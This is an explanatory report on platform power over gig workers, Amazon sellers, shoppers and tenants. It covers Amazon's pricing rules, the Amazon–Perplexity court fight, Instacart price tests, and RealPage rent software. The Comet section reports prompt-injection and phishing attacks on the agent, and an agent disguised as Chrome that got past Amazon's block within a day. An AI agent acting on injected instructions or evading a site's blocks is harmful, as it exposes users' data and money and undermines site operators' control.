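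The EU's new directive on gig work will also give workers the right to get information about automated systems, have a human review significant decisions, and contest decisions that affect their working conditions, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). These rights could help a driver find out how an app calculates pay, but they don't set a minimum pay rate. Drivers in Britain won't get them from the directive because Britain has left the EU.

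A directive takes full effect only once each country has written it into national law, and the deadline for this one was 2 December 2026. All but four of the 27 member states missed it, Stawiska (2026) reported in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, and unions warn that some governments plan to weaken existing protections. The four are Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania, according to Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) found in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that about half of the countries without a law were debating one just before the deadline. They report that about 43 million people in the EU work through apps and that governments that missed the deadline risk fines.

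Germany shows why employee status may not be enough. Food delivery platforms there use subcontractors, so some riders are what Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) call *Employees without Employers*. The Bundesrat, which represents the German states, has asked the federal government for a bill and suggested requiring platforms to employ their riders directly. Bronowicka and Kocher support a ban on subcontracting, because a rider has little to gain from bargaining with a subcontractor if the platform's software sets the terms.

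## Amazon: dependent sellers and the fight over shoppers' own AI agents

Independent sellers on Amazon's marketplace are in a similar position to Uber's drivers. Amazon needs them as a group, because shoppers would find far fewer products without them, but it can do without almost any one of them. Unlike the drivers, sellers set their own prices, but the US government accuses Amazon of influencing those prices, including the ones they charge on other websites. Shoppers depend on Amazon too, because it chooses which products they see first. Since 2025, the company has been fighting in court over whether shoppers may use AI agents to shop for them.

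### Why a cheaper rival struggles to grow

Shoppers prefer a marketplace with many sellers, and sellers prefer one with many shoppers. Economists call this a network effect. Both groups benefit, since a shopper can compare thousands of offers in one search and a small manufacturer can reach the whole country without opening a shop. The network effect also makes a large marketplace hard to leave and hard to compete with.

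Suppose a seller spends $500 a month keeping listings and stock up to date on a new marketplace and earns $10 from every 1,000 visitors, so it breaks even at 50,000 visitors. Visitors only keep coming back if they find at least 5,000 sellers. A site with 30,000 visitors and 3,000 sellers will shrink, because each seller earns $300 and spends $500. A site with 60,000 visitors and 6,000 sellers will grow. On a marketplace with a million visitors, the same seller would earn $10,000 a month, and the owner could raise fees by thousands of dollars before the seller did better by leaving. Leaving is even harder if the seller has good reviews that it can't take along.

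Sellers can list on several marketplaces, though, and a newcomer with low fees can get round the network effect if sellers pass the savings on to shoppers. A shopper who could save $10 on a lamp might well visit a site that sold little else. The newcomer's chances therefore depend heavily on whether sellers feel free to charge less there.

### How sellers get seen

Amazon has too many offers for anyone to look through, so a seller's income depends on where Amazon's software places its products. When several sellers offer the same item, Amazon usually lists them on one page and assigns the main purchase button to one of them. Shoppers have to look for the other offers, even when the price is the same.

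*Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter an outside lawyer wrote for Amazon, lists some of the information the store uses to help people find products, including reviews, price, availability, delivery speed, return rates and the shopper's own history. These are all sensible things to consider, but a seller whose product drops from the first page of results to the fourth can't easily tell which of them caused it, or whether something else did.

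Sellers can also pay for a better position. Suppose two sellers each sell 100 lamps a month at a profit of $10 per lamp. Advertising costs $300 and wins 50 sales from the other seller if that seller doesn't advertise. If neither advertises, each makes $1,000. A seller who advertises alone makes $1,200 and leaves the other with $500, so both have a reason to advertise. If both do, each still sells 100 lamps but makes only $700, and Amazon collects $600.

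Advertising can help a new seller with no reviews find customers, but Amazon has a strong interest in selling it whether or not it helps. An August 2025 edition of Modern Retail's trade newsletter *The Amazon Effect* put the company's advertising business at $56 billion and noted that it is built around people browsing the site.

### When a discount elsewhere costs sales on Amazon

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition law, and 17 state attorneys general sued Amazon in September 2023 after a four-year investigation. They accuse Amazon of running an illegal monopoly, in part by fighting sellers' efforts to charge less on other platforms, according to Reuters' *US judge sets October 2026 trial for FTC antitrust suit against Amazon*. The FTC claims Amazon's rules created an artificial price floor across online retail, Law360 reports.

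An invented example shows how a penalty for discounts could do this. A seller makes a lamp for $30 and sells it on Amazon for $60. Amazon takes $24, a take rate of 40 percent: $9 in commission (15 percent), $9 for storage and delivery, and $6 for advertising. The seller makes $6. A rival site charges the seller only $3, plus the same $9 for delivery, so the seller could make $8 there at a price of $50. But if the seller offers that lower price, Amazon penalizes it by connecting the purchase button on Amazon to another seller.

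| Price on Amazon | Price on rival site | Does Amazon penalise the discount? | Sold on Amazon | Sold on rival site | Seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | $60 | No discount | 900 | 50 | $6,300 |
| $60 | $50 | No | 800 | 300 | $7,200 |
| $60 | $50 | Yes | 160 | 400 | $4,160 |

Without the penalty, the seller does best by charging $50 on the rival site, which then gains customers. The penalty makes $60 on both sites the seller's best choice, so people who never use Amazon pay $10 more for the lamp, and the rival can't use its low fees to grow. If Amazon raised its fees by another $5, the seller would have a reason to raise both prices.

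A shop can defend such a rule as a service to its customers, who would stop trusting a shop that kept promoting a $60 lamp they could find elsewhere for $50. The rule would sometimes lower prices. If selling on Amazon cost the seller only $12, as on the rival site, the seller could match the $50 price and still make $8. But in the example, the seller would lose $2.50 on a $50 lamp after Amazon's fees, so it can't match that price. The effect of a penalty depends on how high the fees are and which price sellers change in response, and a court would need evidence about both.

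### Where the lawsuits stand

In autumn 2024, Judge John Chun let the FTC's case go ahead but dismissed a few of the states' claims, Fortune (2024) reported. A ruling at that stage means only that the allegations, if true, could amount to a violation. Chun originally planned the trial for October 2026, but it will now start on 29 March 2027, according to MLex's *US FTC-Amazon antitrust trial pushed back to March 2027*. He will decide the case without a jury.

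The two sides have also fought over the evidence. In February 2026, the FTC asked Chun to assume that Amazon had used an auto-deleting messaging app to hide how anticompetitive its pricing rules were. Amazon called the accusation reckless and asked for an independent official to examine it, according to Law360. Missing messages could make it harder to establish why Amazon adopted its rules, though sales records should still show what happened to prices.

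California may get a verdict first. The state sued in 2022, alleging that Amazon's pricing practices stifle competition between online shops and raise prices on and off Amazon. In April 2026, a San Francisco court refused to give Amazon an early win on a claim important to its defence, and trial is due in January 2027, according to *Attorney General Bonta Delivers Prime Victory Against Amazon* (2026), published by the California Attorney General, whose office is suing. No court has yet found in either case that Amazon's rules raised prices.

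### What Comet does in the store

Shoppers have more leverage over a shop if they can easily find out what else is on offer. Comparing twenty lamps on five sites takes an evening, so many people settle for something near the top of Amazon's first page. An AI agent could do the comparison for them.

Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional agent, the Assistant. Someone can ask it to find a product on Amazon and buy it through their own account. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, and Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describe how it works:

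1. Comet, running on the user's computer, requests a page from Amazon and displays it, as any browser would.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers with the user's request.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions, such as which item to click.
4. The Assistant carries them out in the browser, which then requests the next page from Amazon.

Perplexity's servers never connect to Amazon's. The user's computer does that, and this detail later decided the appeal.

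An agent like this threatens part of Amazon's income even if it buys as much as a person would. In the lamp example, Amazon makes $6 of its $24 from advertising. If agents skipped sponsored results and sellers stopped paying for them, Amazon would be left with $18. The seller could cut the price to about $53 and still make $6. Both shoppers and sellers would gain some leverage, because sellers would no longer have to pay to be noticed.

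That outcome depends on the agent working only for the shopper. The agent's maker could instead sell places in its recommendations, and sellers would then pay a different company to be seen.

Perplexity told the court that Amazon was trying to suppress a competing product that undermines its advertising and upselling, according to the law firm Jones Day (2026). In August 2025, before the suit, the analyst Eric Seufert had similarly argued that shops want to control the relationship with their customers and make money from customer data through advertising, and that outside agents interfere with both, PPC Land recounts. Semafor reported that Amazon is also working on its own automated shopping tools. Amazon would therefore have a reason to keep agents out even if they were perfectly safe, though this doesn't prove that its stated objections are insincere.

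### Amazon's objections

Amazon and Perplexity first clashed in November 2024, when Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed. Kaba complains that this broke the terms of Amazon Prime and could have made returns difficult for customers. Perplexity agreed to stop. In August 2025, Amazon noticed that Comet's agent was logging into shoppers' own accounts and appearing as an ordinary Google Chrome browser. According to Amazon's complaint, as reported by PPC Land, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August, and Perplexity released a version that got past it within 24 hours.

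In the letter of 31 October, Kaba demanded that Comet identify itself and gave Perplexity until the following Monday to agree. He also argued that the agent served shoppers badly because it might not choose the best price or delivery method and did not let them add an item to an existing delivery. This is a weak reason for Amazon to decide for shoppers, since anyone who minded could stop using Comet.

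The security objection is more serious. An agent reads web pages and acts on them, so an attacker can hide instructions in a page that the agent may follow, which is called prompt injection. Kaba cited published reports of an attack that could make Comet steal its user's data with a single click. He also cited reports of a test in which Comet opened an obvious phishing email, visited the fraudulent site and asked its user for their bank login. Perplexity's terms also gave the company broad rights to collect passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them safe. These are good reasons to be careful with Comet anywhere on the web. Kaba did not name any Amazon customer who had lost money or data through Comet.

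Amazon could still lose money and trust through fraud on a customer's account, and it can't watch for that fraud if it can't tell an agent from a person. But Perplexity had a reason not to identify its agent, because Amazon could then block it. In its public reply, Perplexity said that companies have no right to discriminate against people based on which AI they choose to represent them, and that a user's agent works for the user "and certainly not for Amazon" (Digital Commerce 360, 2025). A rule could require agents to identify themselves and let shops turn them away only for genuine security reasons. That would give each side much of what it says it wants. But Amazon would have an incentive to claim many such reasons, and someone would have to decide which were genuine.

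### Who enters the site, the shopper or Perplexity?

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of computer fraud for not disclosing when Comet was shopping for a real person, as Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reported. The main claim was under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a 1986 US law against hacking. A company can sue under it if someone intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, obtains information and causes at least $5,000 in losses within a year. Amazon also sued under a similar California law.

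On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. It barred Perplexity from using AI agents on Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the Amazon data its agents had obtained. Chesney relied on a 2016 decision against Power Ventures, a company that kept accessing Facebook after Facebook blocked it and told it to stop. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that, under this reasoning, a shopper's permission was not enough, because Amazon had refused its own.

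Perplexity appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, put the injunction on hold before it could take effect. Perplexity had asked Chesney to make Amazon post a $1 billion bond, based on Perplexity's market value. Chesney refused because there was too little information to estimate what Perplexity would lose by being shut out of Amazon alone, PPC Land reports.

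At the hearing in June, appeals judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be giving Perplexity the key to Amazon's computers, which Perplexity then entered. Another judge, John Hinderaker, said that the 1986 law was "not really built" to deal with AI, according to a Reuters report carried by Stockopedia.

On 4 August, the court ruled for Perplexity. It found that only the user's browser communicated directly with Amazon's servers, and that the user, rather than Perplexity, was using the Assistant to access Amazon. The law punishes a person who gains access, and the court held that the Assistant, however advanced, is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The California claim failed for the same reason.

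Amazon had argued that Perplexity's servers played an active role because they sent instructions to the Assistant. The court accepted that they sent instructions but did not think this amounted to entering Amazon's computers. By the same logic, someone who guides a friend round a shop by phone hasn't entered the shop. The comparison is imperfect because a person using Comet may not be watching when the agent clicks.

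Another reason the judges read the law narrowly is that it applies in criminal cases as well as private suits, and courts resolve doubts about criminal laws in the defendant's favour. If using an agent without Amazon's consent counted as unauthorised access, shoppers could be committing a crime by helping Perplexity gain that access. The judges also wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

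EFF, a digital rights group, filed a brief that helped the court understand how Comet works. It welcomed the decision because large companies often use this law against people who build tools for users. A win for Amazon could also have affected much simpler software. The ACLU's *Sigificant Internet Freedom Issues at Stake in Legal Battle* lists ad blockers, price trackers and screen readers for people with low vision among the tools at risk. A website might want to forbid some of these for commercial reasons, even though they only change how the user's own computer handles a page.

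### A narrow right to send an agent

The decision depended on the fact that Comet connects to Amazon from the shopper's own computer. If another company ran a similar browser on its own servers, a shopper could give the same instructions and receive the same lamp, but the company's computers would connect to Amazon. The ruling might not protect that company, and Wilson Sonsini advises makers of agents to avoid such direct connections. Agents that run on a user's own machine therefore carry less legal risk, though they are not necessarily safer to use.

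The court stressed that it was not creating a new set of rules for AI agents. It left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws. Amazon might argue, for example, that Perplexity induces shoppers to break their contracts or interferes with Amazon's property. The court added in a footnote that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users.

That footnote matters to shoppers. In a comment on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the decision leaves them. If the user is the one accessing Amazon, the user may also be the one breaking Amazon's terms. Perplexity has lawyers and investors to help it through a long dispute, but a shopper whose account Amazon closed would probably have to shop elsewhere or give up the agent.

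Goldman sees problems on both sides. People visit too many sites to check each one's terms first, so ordinary browsing would become risky if any site owner could turn their wishes into legal barriers. But site owners need to keep out hostile traffic, and Amazon had made it very clear that it didn't want these agents.

Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reports that on 18 August Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless". The court refused on 10 September. The case then continued in the lower court because the appeal had concerned only the injunction.

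*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed a revised complaint that relies on contract law instead of hacking law. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. This is an allegation by the losing side, but it could matter because the ruling applies to the facts before the judges. If Comet worked differently from what they were told, Amazon could argue that the court's reasoning no longer applies.

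### Blocking agents without hacking law

The Ninth Circuit stopped Amazon from using computer-crime law against Comet on the facts it had seen, but it did not order Amazon to let agents in. Amazon doesn't need a court's help to block an agent it can recognise. Over the same weekend, it began blocking Muse, an AI assistant from Meta, after Meta declined its request to remove Amazon's store from Muse. People who sent Muse to shop on Amazon saw a message saying that an unauthorised agent violated the Conditions of Use, to which customers had agreed.

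Amazon told reporters that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to capture and store customers' login details. It also objected that Muse bypasses the personalised parts of its shopping pages. When Meta launched Muse, it said the assistant can use passwords and payment details from secure storage without seeing them. The companies' statements about login details could both be true, since Amazon was describing what is stored and Meta was describing what the assistant can read.

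The terms Amazon is enforcing are older than the lawsuit. Kaba wrote that Amazon had told Perplexity in early August 2025 that its Conditions of Use require agents to act transparently. The visible changes since then have mostly been technical. Besides putting up barriers against Comet and Muse, Amazon has added AI companies' software to robots.txt, a public file listing the pages that automated visitors should avoid. Modern Retail reported that Amazon added more of OpenAI's software in November 2025. Digiday reported that Walmart and eBay had made no such changes when a newsletter checked, and that compliance with these files is voluntary. A browser that passes itself off as Chrome can ignore them. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reports that Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents as well.

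An Amazon spokesperson compared agents to food delivery apps, saying the apps should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. Like delivery apps, Perplexity and Meta run their own businesses on top of another company's. But a shopper with an Amazon account already has permission to shop there, so the agent is more like a personal assistant sent with a shopping list. That comparison has limits too, because one company's software could shop for millions of people and expose them all to the same security flaw.

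FitzGerald (2026) sees the dispute as a test of whether dominant platforms can control who enters the market for AI agents. Amazon would prefer that makers of agents need its agreement before they can operate in its store. The piece appeared in *The Corner Newsletter*, published by the Open Markets Institute, an advocacy group critical of large corporations.

Retailers and AI companies are already making deals of this kind. OpenAI's agreement with Walmart lets customers buy Walmart's products inside ChatGPT. When an interviewer asked OpenAI's Sam Altman whether Amazon would accept a similar deal, Altman said that in Amazon's place he would fight back. A deal can make an agent more reliable, since the shop can supply accurate prices and stock levels and help prevent fraud. It also gives the shop leverage over the agent's maker. If Amazon could withdraw its consent at any time, it could ask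 for its sponsored products to appear in the agent's results, and a company that had built its service around access to Amazon would find it hard to refuse.

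## Software that sets grocery prices and rents

The FTC accuses Amazon of using its rules to influence what sellers charge. Software can also weaken buyers by calculating prices. A shop can use it to test how high a price shoppers will accept, or to charge each of them a different amount. Shoppers then lose leverage because the seller knows more. Tenants lose leverage when competing landlords take advice from the same program, because their alternatives get worse. A tenant who leaves one building may find much the same rent next door.

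### Five prices for the same eggs

In September 2025, volunteers across the US filled identical baskets on Instacart, a grocery delivery and pickup platform, to check whether they would see the same prices. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes the investigation, which the think tank ran with the consumer organisation Consumer Reports and the journalism non-profit More Perfect Union. The five tests each used a different Safeway or Target store. Four were held over video calls and one in a conference room in Washington, D.C. In each test, participants chose the same store, added the same 18 to 20 items at the same time, and took screenshots without buying anything.

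The investigation involved 437 shoppers, but many submitted incomplete screenshots or picked the wrong product, so the results come from 193 people. About 74 percent of the items had more than one price. Among those items, the highest price was on average 13 percent above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23 percent. At one Safeway, a dozen eggs cost $3.99, $4.28, $4.59, $4.69 or $4.79, depending on the shopper. Totals for the whole basket differed by about 7 percent on average.

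Most shoppers fell into groups whose members all saw the same price for each item. At a Target in Saint Paul, Minnesota, nearly everyone was in one of seven groups, whose totals ranged from $81.24 to $86.78.

Groundwork Collaborative applied the 7 percent to the $17,424 that Instacart says a household of four adults spends on groceries annually, and concluded that the price differences could cost such a household about $1,200 a year. Grocery Dive reported that Instacart called this figure "wildly misleading" because it extrapolated from short, random tests of one unusual basket to a whole year. The objection is sound, because a household would pay $1,200 more only if it landed in the most expensive group every time and was compared with one that always landed in the cheapest.

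The lowest price may not be the right benchmark either. At the Seattle Safeway, 62 percent of shoppers saw a box of crackers at its highest price, $4.89, and the rest saw a lower price. If $4.89 was the normal price, the test gave some people a discount and charged nobody extra. At the Target in North Canton, Ohio, by contrast, nearly 63 percent saw one of the two lowest totals. The screenshots show that people saw different prices, but not what they would have paid without the tests.

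### Did Instacart use personal data?

The researchers checked whether prices varied with age, race, gender, income or, in some of the tests, earlier use of Instacart. They found only small differences that were not statistically significant. The investigation did not show that Instacart used personal data to set anyone's price, but it cannot rule this out, because 193 volunteers across five stores are a small sample and Instacart may have data about its customers that the researchers did not collect.

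Instacart said it assigned customers to prices at random and used no personal or demographic data. It said only ten retailers took part, all of which already charged more on Instacart than in their shops. It added that food brands advertising on the platform may use data about shoppers' behaviour to decide on discounts, so its denial covered listed prices but not all discounts. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, published slides that contrast the claim of random testing with pricing patents held by Instacart and Eversight, a company it bought in 2022. The patents are weak evidence against Instacart's claim, since companies patent many things they never use.

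Instacart also said that retailers set their own prices, but Target replied that it had no business relationship with Instacart. Instacart then acknowledged that it had copied Target's public prices, added a charge to cover its own costs, and been testing how large that charge should be.

Random price tests can weaken shoppers' position without using anyone's personal data. Suppose a box of crackers costs a shop $3. The software offers it to 100 people at $4, and 50 buy it. It offers it to another 100 at $4.80, and 45 buy it. The shop makes a profit of $50 at the first price and $81 at the second, so it has a reason to charge everyone $4.80. Instacart claimed on its website that Eversight's software could raise a grocer's sales by 1 to 3 percent, and said that "end shoppers are not aware that they're in an experiment". Customers in a physical shop can all read the same price tag, but online,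 hundreds of people had to compare screens to discover that their prices differed.

Customers turned out to have some leverage once the findings came out on 9 December 2025. Members of Congress soon wrote to Instacart and the FTC. On 22 December, Instacart announced that it was ending all item price tests and that families shopping at the same store at the same time would see the same prices. Retailers and brands can still test promotions, according to Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers*. Promotions can also be confusing. At one Safeway in the investigation, everyone saw ketchup for $4.99, but the crossed-out "original" price ranged from $5.29 to $5.59.

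### Tools that do use personal data

Personalised pricing means setting a person's price from data about that person. Critics and some laws call it surveillance pricing. In July 2024, the FTC ordered eight companies that sell or advise on pricing tools to explain how the tools work. The FTC (2025) published early findings the following January, based on documents from six of the companies, including Mastercard and McKinsey. Together, the six had at least 250 clients, such as grocers, clothes shops and department stores.

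The tools could draw on a shopper's location, past purchases, and smaller signals such as how far down a page they scrolled. A client could use the results to set prices, choose who gets a discount, or decide which products appear first. FTC staff gave the example of a pharmacy that leaves regular customers out of a promotion because they would probably buy anyway. In another, a shop infers that someone who orders infant formula with fast delivery is a rushed parent who may care less about price.

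Several companies told the FTC that their tools increased clients' revenue by 2 to 5 percent, and several said that they raised margins by 1 to 4 percent. These companies sell the tools, so they have an interest in reporting large gains. Many of the FTC's examples are hypothetical, and some of the companies disputed that their products set individual prices. The findings show that businesses can buy such tools, but not how many shoppers have paid more because of them.

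In a 2025 dissenting statement, Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson complained that the FTC's outgoing Democratic majority had rushed out the findings to get another press release before President Trump took office. Ferguson has since become the agency's chair. Groundwork Collaborative says the new administration shelved the study, which would leave unanswered how much shoppers actually pay.

### Why personalised prices can help a poorer shopper

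Some people can only afford a product if they pay less than others do. Suppose a meal kit costs a shop $2 to supply, and three shoppers would pay at most $14, $10 and $5 for it. If the shop has to charge everyone the same price, it makes the most profit at $10, earning $16 from two sales. With a good estimate of what each person would pay, it could charge them $13, $10 and $4 instead.

| | Most they would pay | Gain at a single price of $10 | Personalised price | Gain at the personalised price |
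|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer shopper | $14 | $4 | $13 | $1 |
| Middle-income shopper | $10 | $0 | $10 | $0 |
| Poorer shopper | $5 | Doesn't buy | $4 | $1 |
| All shoppers | | $4 | | $2 |
| Shop's profit | | $16 | | $21 |

The poorer shopper can now afford the meal kit and is $1 better off. Shoppers as a group gain only half as much as before, and the shop makes $5 more. The total gain rises from $20 to $23 because of the extra sale. Steptoe, a law firm, similarly argues that a targeted coupon discount can increase the total economic surplus by persuading someone to buy who otherwise wouldn't. This is true, but the shop can take the whole increase and some of what its customers gained before.

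The example also assumes that poorer people would pay less, but the software estimates what someone is willing to pay, which depends on their alternatives as well as their income. A poor shopper with no car, whose only other option is an expensive corner shop, might pay $14, while a richer one who can easily compare five supermarkets might refuse to pay more than $6. The software would then charge the poorer person more. If a rival sold the meal kit to everyone for $6, the shop couldn't charge anyone who knew about it much more than that, so good alternatives protect shoppers even from a seller that knows a lot about them.

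### What the pricing laws cover

US states have started to restrict personalised pricing, mostly for groceries. The table is based on *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig's review of the rules as of September 2026.

| State | Main rule on personalised pricing | Takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Sellers must disclose that an algorithm used the customer's personal data to set a price | November 2025 |
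| Maryland | Large food shops and delivery services can't use personal data to charge a particular person more for most groceries | October 2026 |
| Connecticut | Retailers and food delivery services can't base prices on personal data, with exceptions for discounts and cost differences | July 2027 |
| New Jersey | Nobody can use personal data to vary the price of groceries or household basics, with narrower exceptions | August 2027 |

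Of the three state bans on surveillance pricing, only Maryland's is in force as of early December 2026. Seattle banned the practice at large grocers in September, and New York City's council approved a ban for all types of retailer in November, according to *New York City bans surveillance pricing* (Berthiaume, 2026). New York's governor has until 31 December to sign a statewide ban. Colorado's governor vetoed a bill in June, the trade group ICSC reports.

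If Instacart's tests were as random as the company says, none of the four state laws in the table would have stopped them, because all four apply only to prices set using personal data. The shop in the example could also use discounts to charge different prices. It could set a standard price of $14 and send the three shoppers coupons for $1, $4 and $10, which would produce the same three prices. Future of Privacy Forum's *Clean-Up on Aisle Three* (2026) explains that Maryland bans only higher prices and exempts promotional offers, so this might be legal there. It would be harder in New Jersey, which requires discounts to have public conditions that apply equally to everyone. New Jersey also lets customers sue, whereas Maryland leaves enforcement to the state and gives businesses 45 days to fix a violation first.

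New York's disclosure rule leaves the decision to the shopper. But the notice doesn't show which data the seller used or whether the price went up or down as a result, so shoppers can't tell whether it is worth looking elsewhere. In January 2026, state Attorney General Letitia James complained that Instacart had put its notice on a page that people could reach only by clicking on fine print.

The FTC also favours disclosure. In August 2026 it proposed a policy under which businesses could be breaking the law if they don't tell customers how they use personal data to set a price. Ferguson said the agency has no authority to ban the practice in all circumstances. The FTC suggests in the draft that informed customers could protect themselves by browsing privately or avoiding retailers that personalise prices. Private browsing won't help much if a shop requires customers to log in, and avoiding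 a retailer puts pressure on it only if customers can shop elsewhere.

### One adviser for competing landlords

A tenant who wants a lower rent can threaten to move, and the threat is stronger if a similar home nearby costs less. RealPage, a Texas software company, makes a program that recommends rents for available apartments every day. The program could reduce the difference in rent between similar homes without needing any information about the tenant. Landlords don't have to follow the recommendations (Fortune, 2025).

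The US government and several states sued RealPage in 2024. According to the Justice Department, the system worked as follows:

1. Competing landlords gave RealPage information that they did not make public, including data on current leases.
2. The software used this information to recommend rents to those same landlords.
3. Some features limited how far the recommended rents could fall or brought competitors' rents closer together.
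4. RealPage also hosted meetings at which managers of competing buildings shared sensitive information.

To see why landlords might benefit from this, suppose two similar buildings have 100 apartments each, and each building's owner can charge $1,500 or $1,600 a month per apartment. The table gives one owner's monthly income, with the number of occupied apartments in brackets.

| | Competitor charges $1,500 | Competitor charges $1,600 |
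|---|---|---|
| Owner charges $1,500 | $145,500 (97) | $148,500 (99) |
| Owner charges $1,600 | $136,000 (85) | $147,200 (92) |

Each owner earns more by charging $1,500, whatever the other charges, so competition keeps rents there. If both charged $1,600, each would earn $1,700 a month more than if both charged $1,500, even with five more of its apartments empty. But either owner could then earn another $1,300 a month by cutting the rent and attracting the other's tenants. A program with access to both buildings' leases could recommend $1,600 to both owners and discourage them from cutting it. A tenant who threatened to leave would then have nowhere cheaper to go, even though both buildings had more empty apartments.

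Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition law, bans agreements between competitors that restrain trade. Two owners who met and agreed to charge $1,600 in rent would clearly break it. Fenwick's *DOJ’s RealPage Settlement* explains that the government accused RealPage and several large property managers of reaching a similar result through shared data and software that discouraged independent decisions. The government also claimed, under section 2, that RealPage used its pool of private data and its contract terms to protect its dominant position.

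Landlords can ignore the software's recommendations, which makes an agreement harder to prove. But if most owners accept them most of the time, a tenant looking for a cheaper home still has fewer to choose from.

### Higher rents or fewer empty homes?

RealPage's lawyer said the company thinks its use of data has lowered rents, filled empty homes and helped competition, according to ProPublica, whose 2022 investigation prompted dozens of tenants to sue. The software could well lower rents and fill homes when demand is weak. Suppose a manager keeps asking for $1,500 out of habit, and 20 of a building's 100 apartments are empty. If a program recommended $1,400 and that filled 15 of them, the owner's monthly income would rise from $120,000 to $133,000 and every tenant would pay less.

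Prosecutors, by contrast, cited a landlord who told RealPage that it had begun raising rents within a week of adopting the software and had raised them by more than 25 percent within 11 months. But this is one landlord's account, and one can't tell how much of the rise the software caused without knowing what happened to rents in similar buildings nearby.

*Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, by the economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim, compared buildings that used pricing software with buildings that did not. Rents in the buildings with the software rose more when the economy was strong and fell more when it was weak. The rent cuts support RealPage's defence, because software that only pushed rents up would not recommend them.

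Calder-Wang and Kim then tested whether the rents looked more like those set by landlords acting independently or together. Coordination between users of the same software fitted the data better, and they estimated that it added about $25 a month to the rent of an affected apartment. In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated a larger increase of $70 a month for apartments whose landlords used pricing algorithms, or $3.8 billion nationwide in 2023.

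The two estimates come to $300 and $840 per apartment per year. Nobody can observe what rents would have been without coordination, so both estimates depend on a model of how tenants choose between buildings. The larger estimate warrants more caution because the Council, which produced it, was part of an administration that was already suing RealPage.

RealPage's defence and the coordination theory could both be partly right, because the software might respond well to changes in demand and still keep rents above the competitive level. Fuller buildings in a weak market do not show that tenants got a competitive rent, because rents could have fallen further if the landlords had not shared their data.

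### What RealPage agreed to change

In November 2025, the Justice Department and RealPage proposed a settlement, subject to court approval. RealPage would stop using competitors' private data to calculate current rents. It could train its models on private data only if the data were at least 12 months old, and the models could not estimate local effects for any area smaller than a state. RealPage would also remove or redesign the features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' rents, accept a court-appointed monitor, and help the government with its case against property managers. The deal includes no financial penalty or finding of wrongdoing (Baker McKenzie, 2025).

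The settlement's terms would remove much of what made coordination possible in the example. An owner who secretly cut the rent to $1,500 could fill the building for a year before the change reached the competitor through RealPage's data, so owners would again be tempted to cut rents. A critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* said the settlement gives "a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy". That seems too strong, but many landlords could still take advice from the same company, and models trained on the same old data might give them similar recommendations. The monitor would have to watch for this.

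Tenants have received money through a separate case. Their law firms, Scott+Scott, Robins Kaplan and Hausfeld (2026), announced settlements worth $359,925,000 in July, and *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court has approved the deal. The total is less than a tenth of what renters lost in 2023 alone, as estimated by the Council of Economic Advisers. If that estimate is roughly right, landlords as a group could have paid the whole sum and still made a net gain.

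The states that sued RealPage alongside the federal government have asked the court to reject the company's argument that the federal deal made their claims pointless, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*.

New state laws may matter more to tenants elsewhere. Since January 2026, Connecticut has banned software that uses competitors' private data to advise landlords on rents or on whether to leave a home empty. New Jersey's law against coordinating rents through algorithms takes effect in July 2027. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers every industry and applies even if the competitors' data are public. However, it applies only when businesses use the shared software as part of an illegal agreement or when someone coerces them into adopting its prices.

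In Connecticut, landlords can still use software that collects the rents their competitors advertise. This could help them match one another's rents, but tenants can read the same adverts, unlike the lease data that landlords gave to RealPage.

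## Search and social media: who directs attention

Search engines and social networks are free for most users and earn their money by selling advertisers access to those users. Like Uber and Amazon, these companies can do without almost any single user or website. Each therefore has little bargaining power alone, even though the companies need users' attention and search engines need the articles and reviews that websites publish.

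### One answer instead of ten links

Google's AI Overview is an answer that a language model writes from several web pages. It usually appears above the ordinary links and lists some of its sources. By mid-2026, 43 percent of US searches produced one, up from 15 percent a year earlier, according to industry figures cited in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (Liu, 2026).

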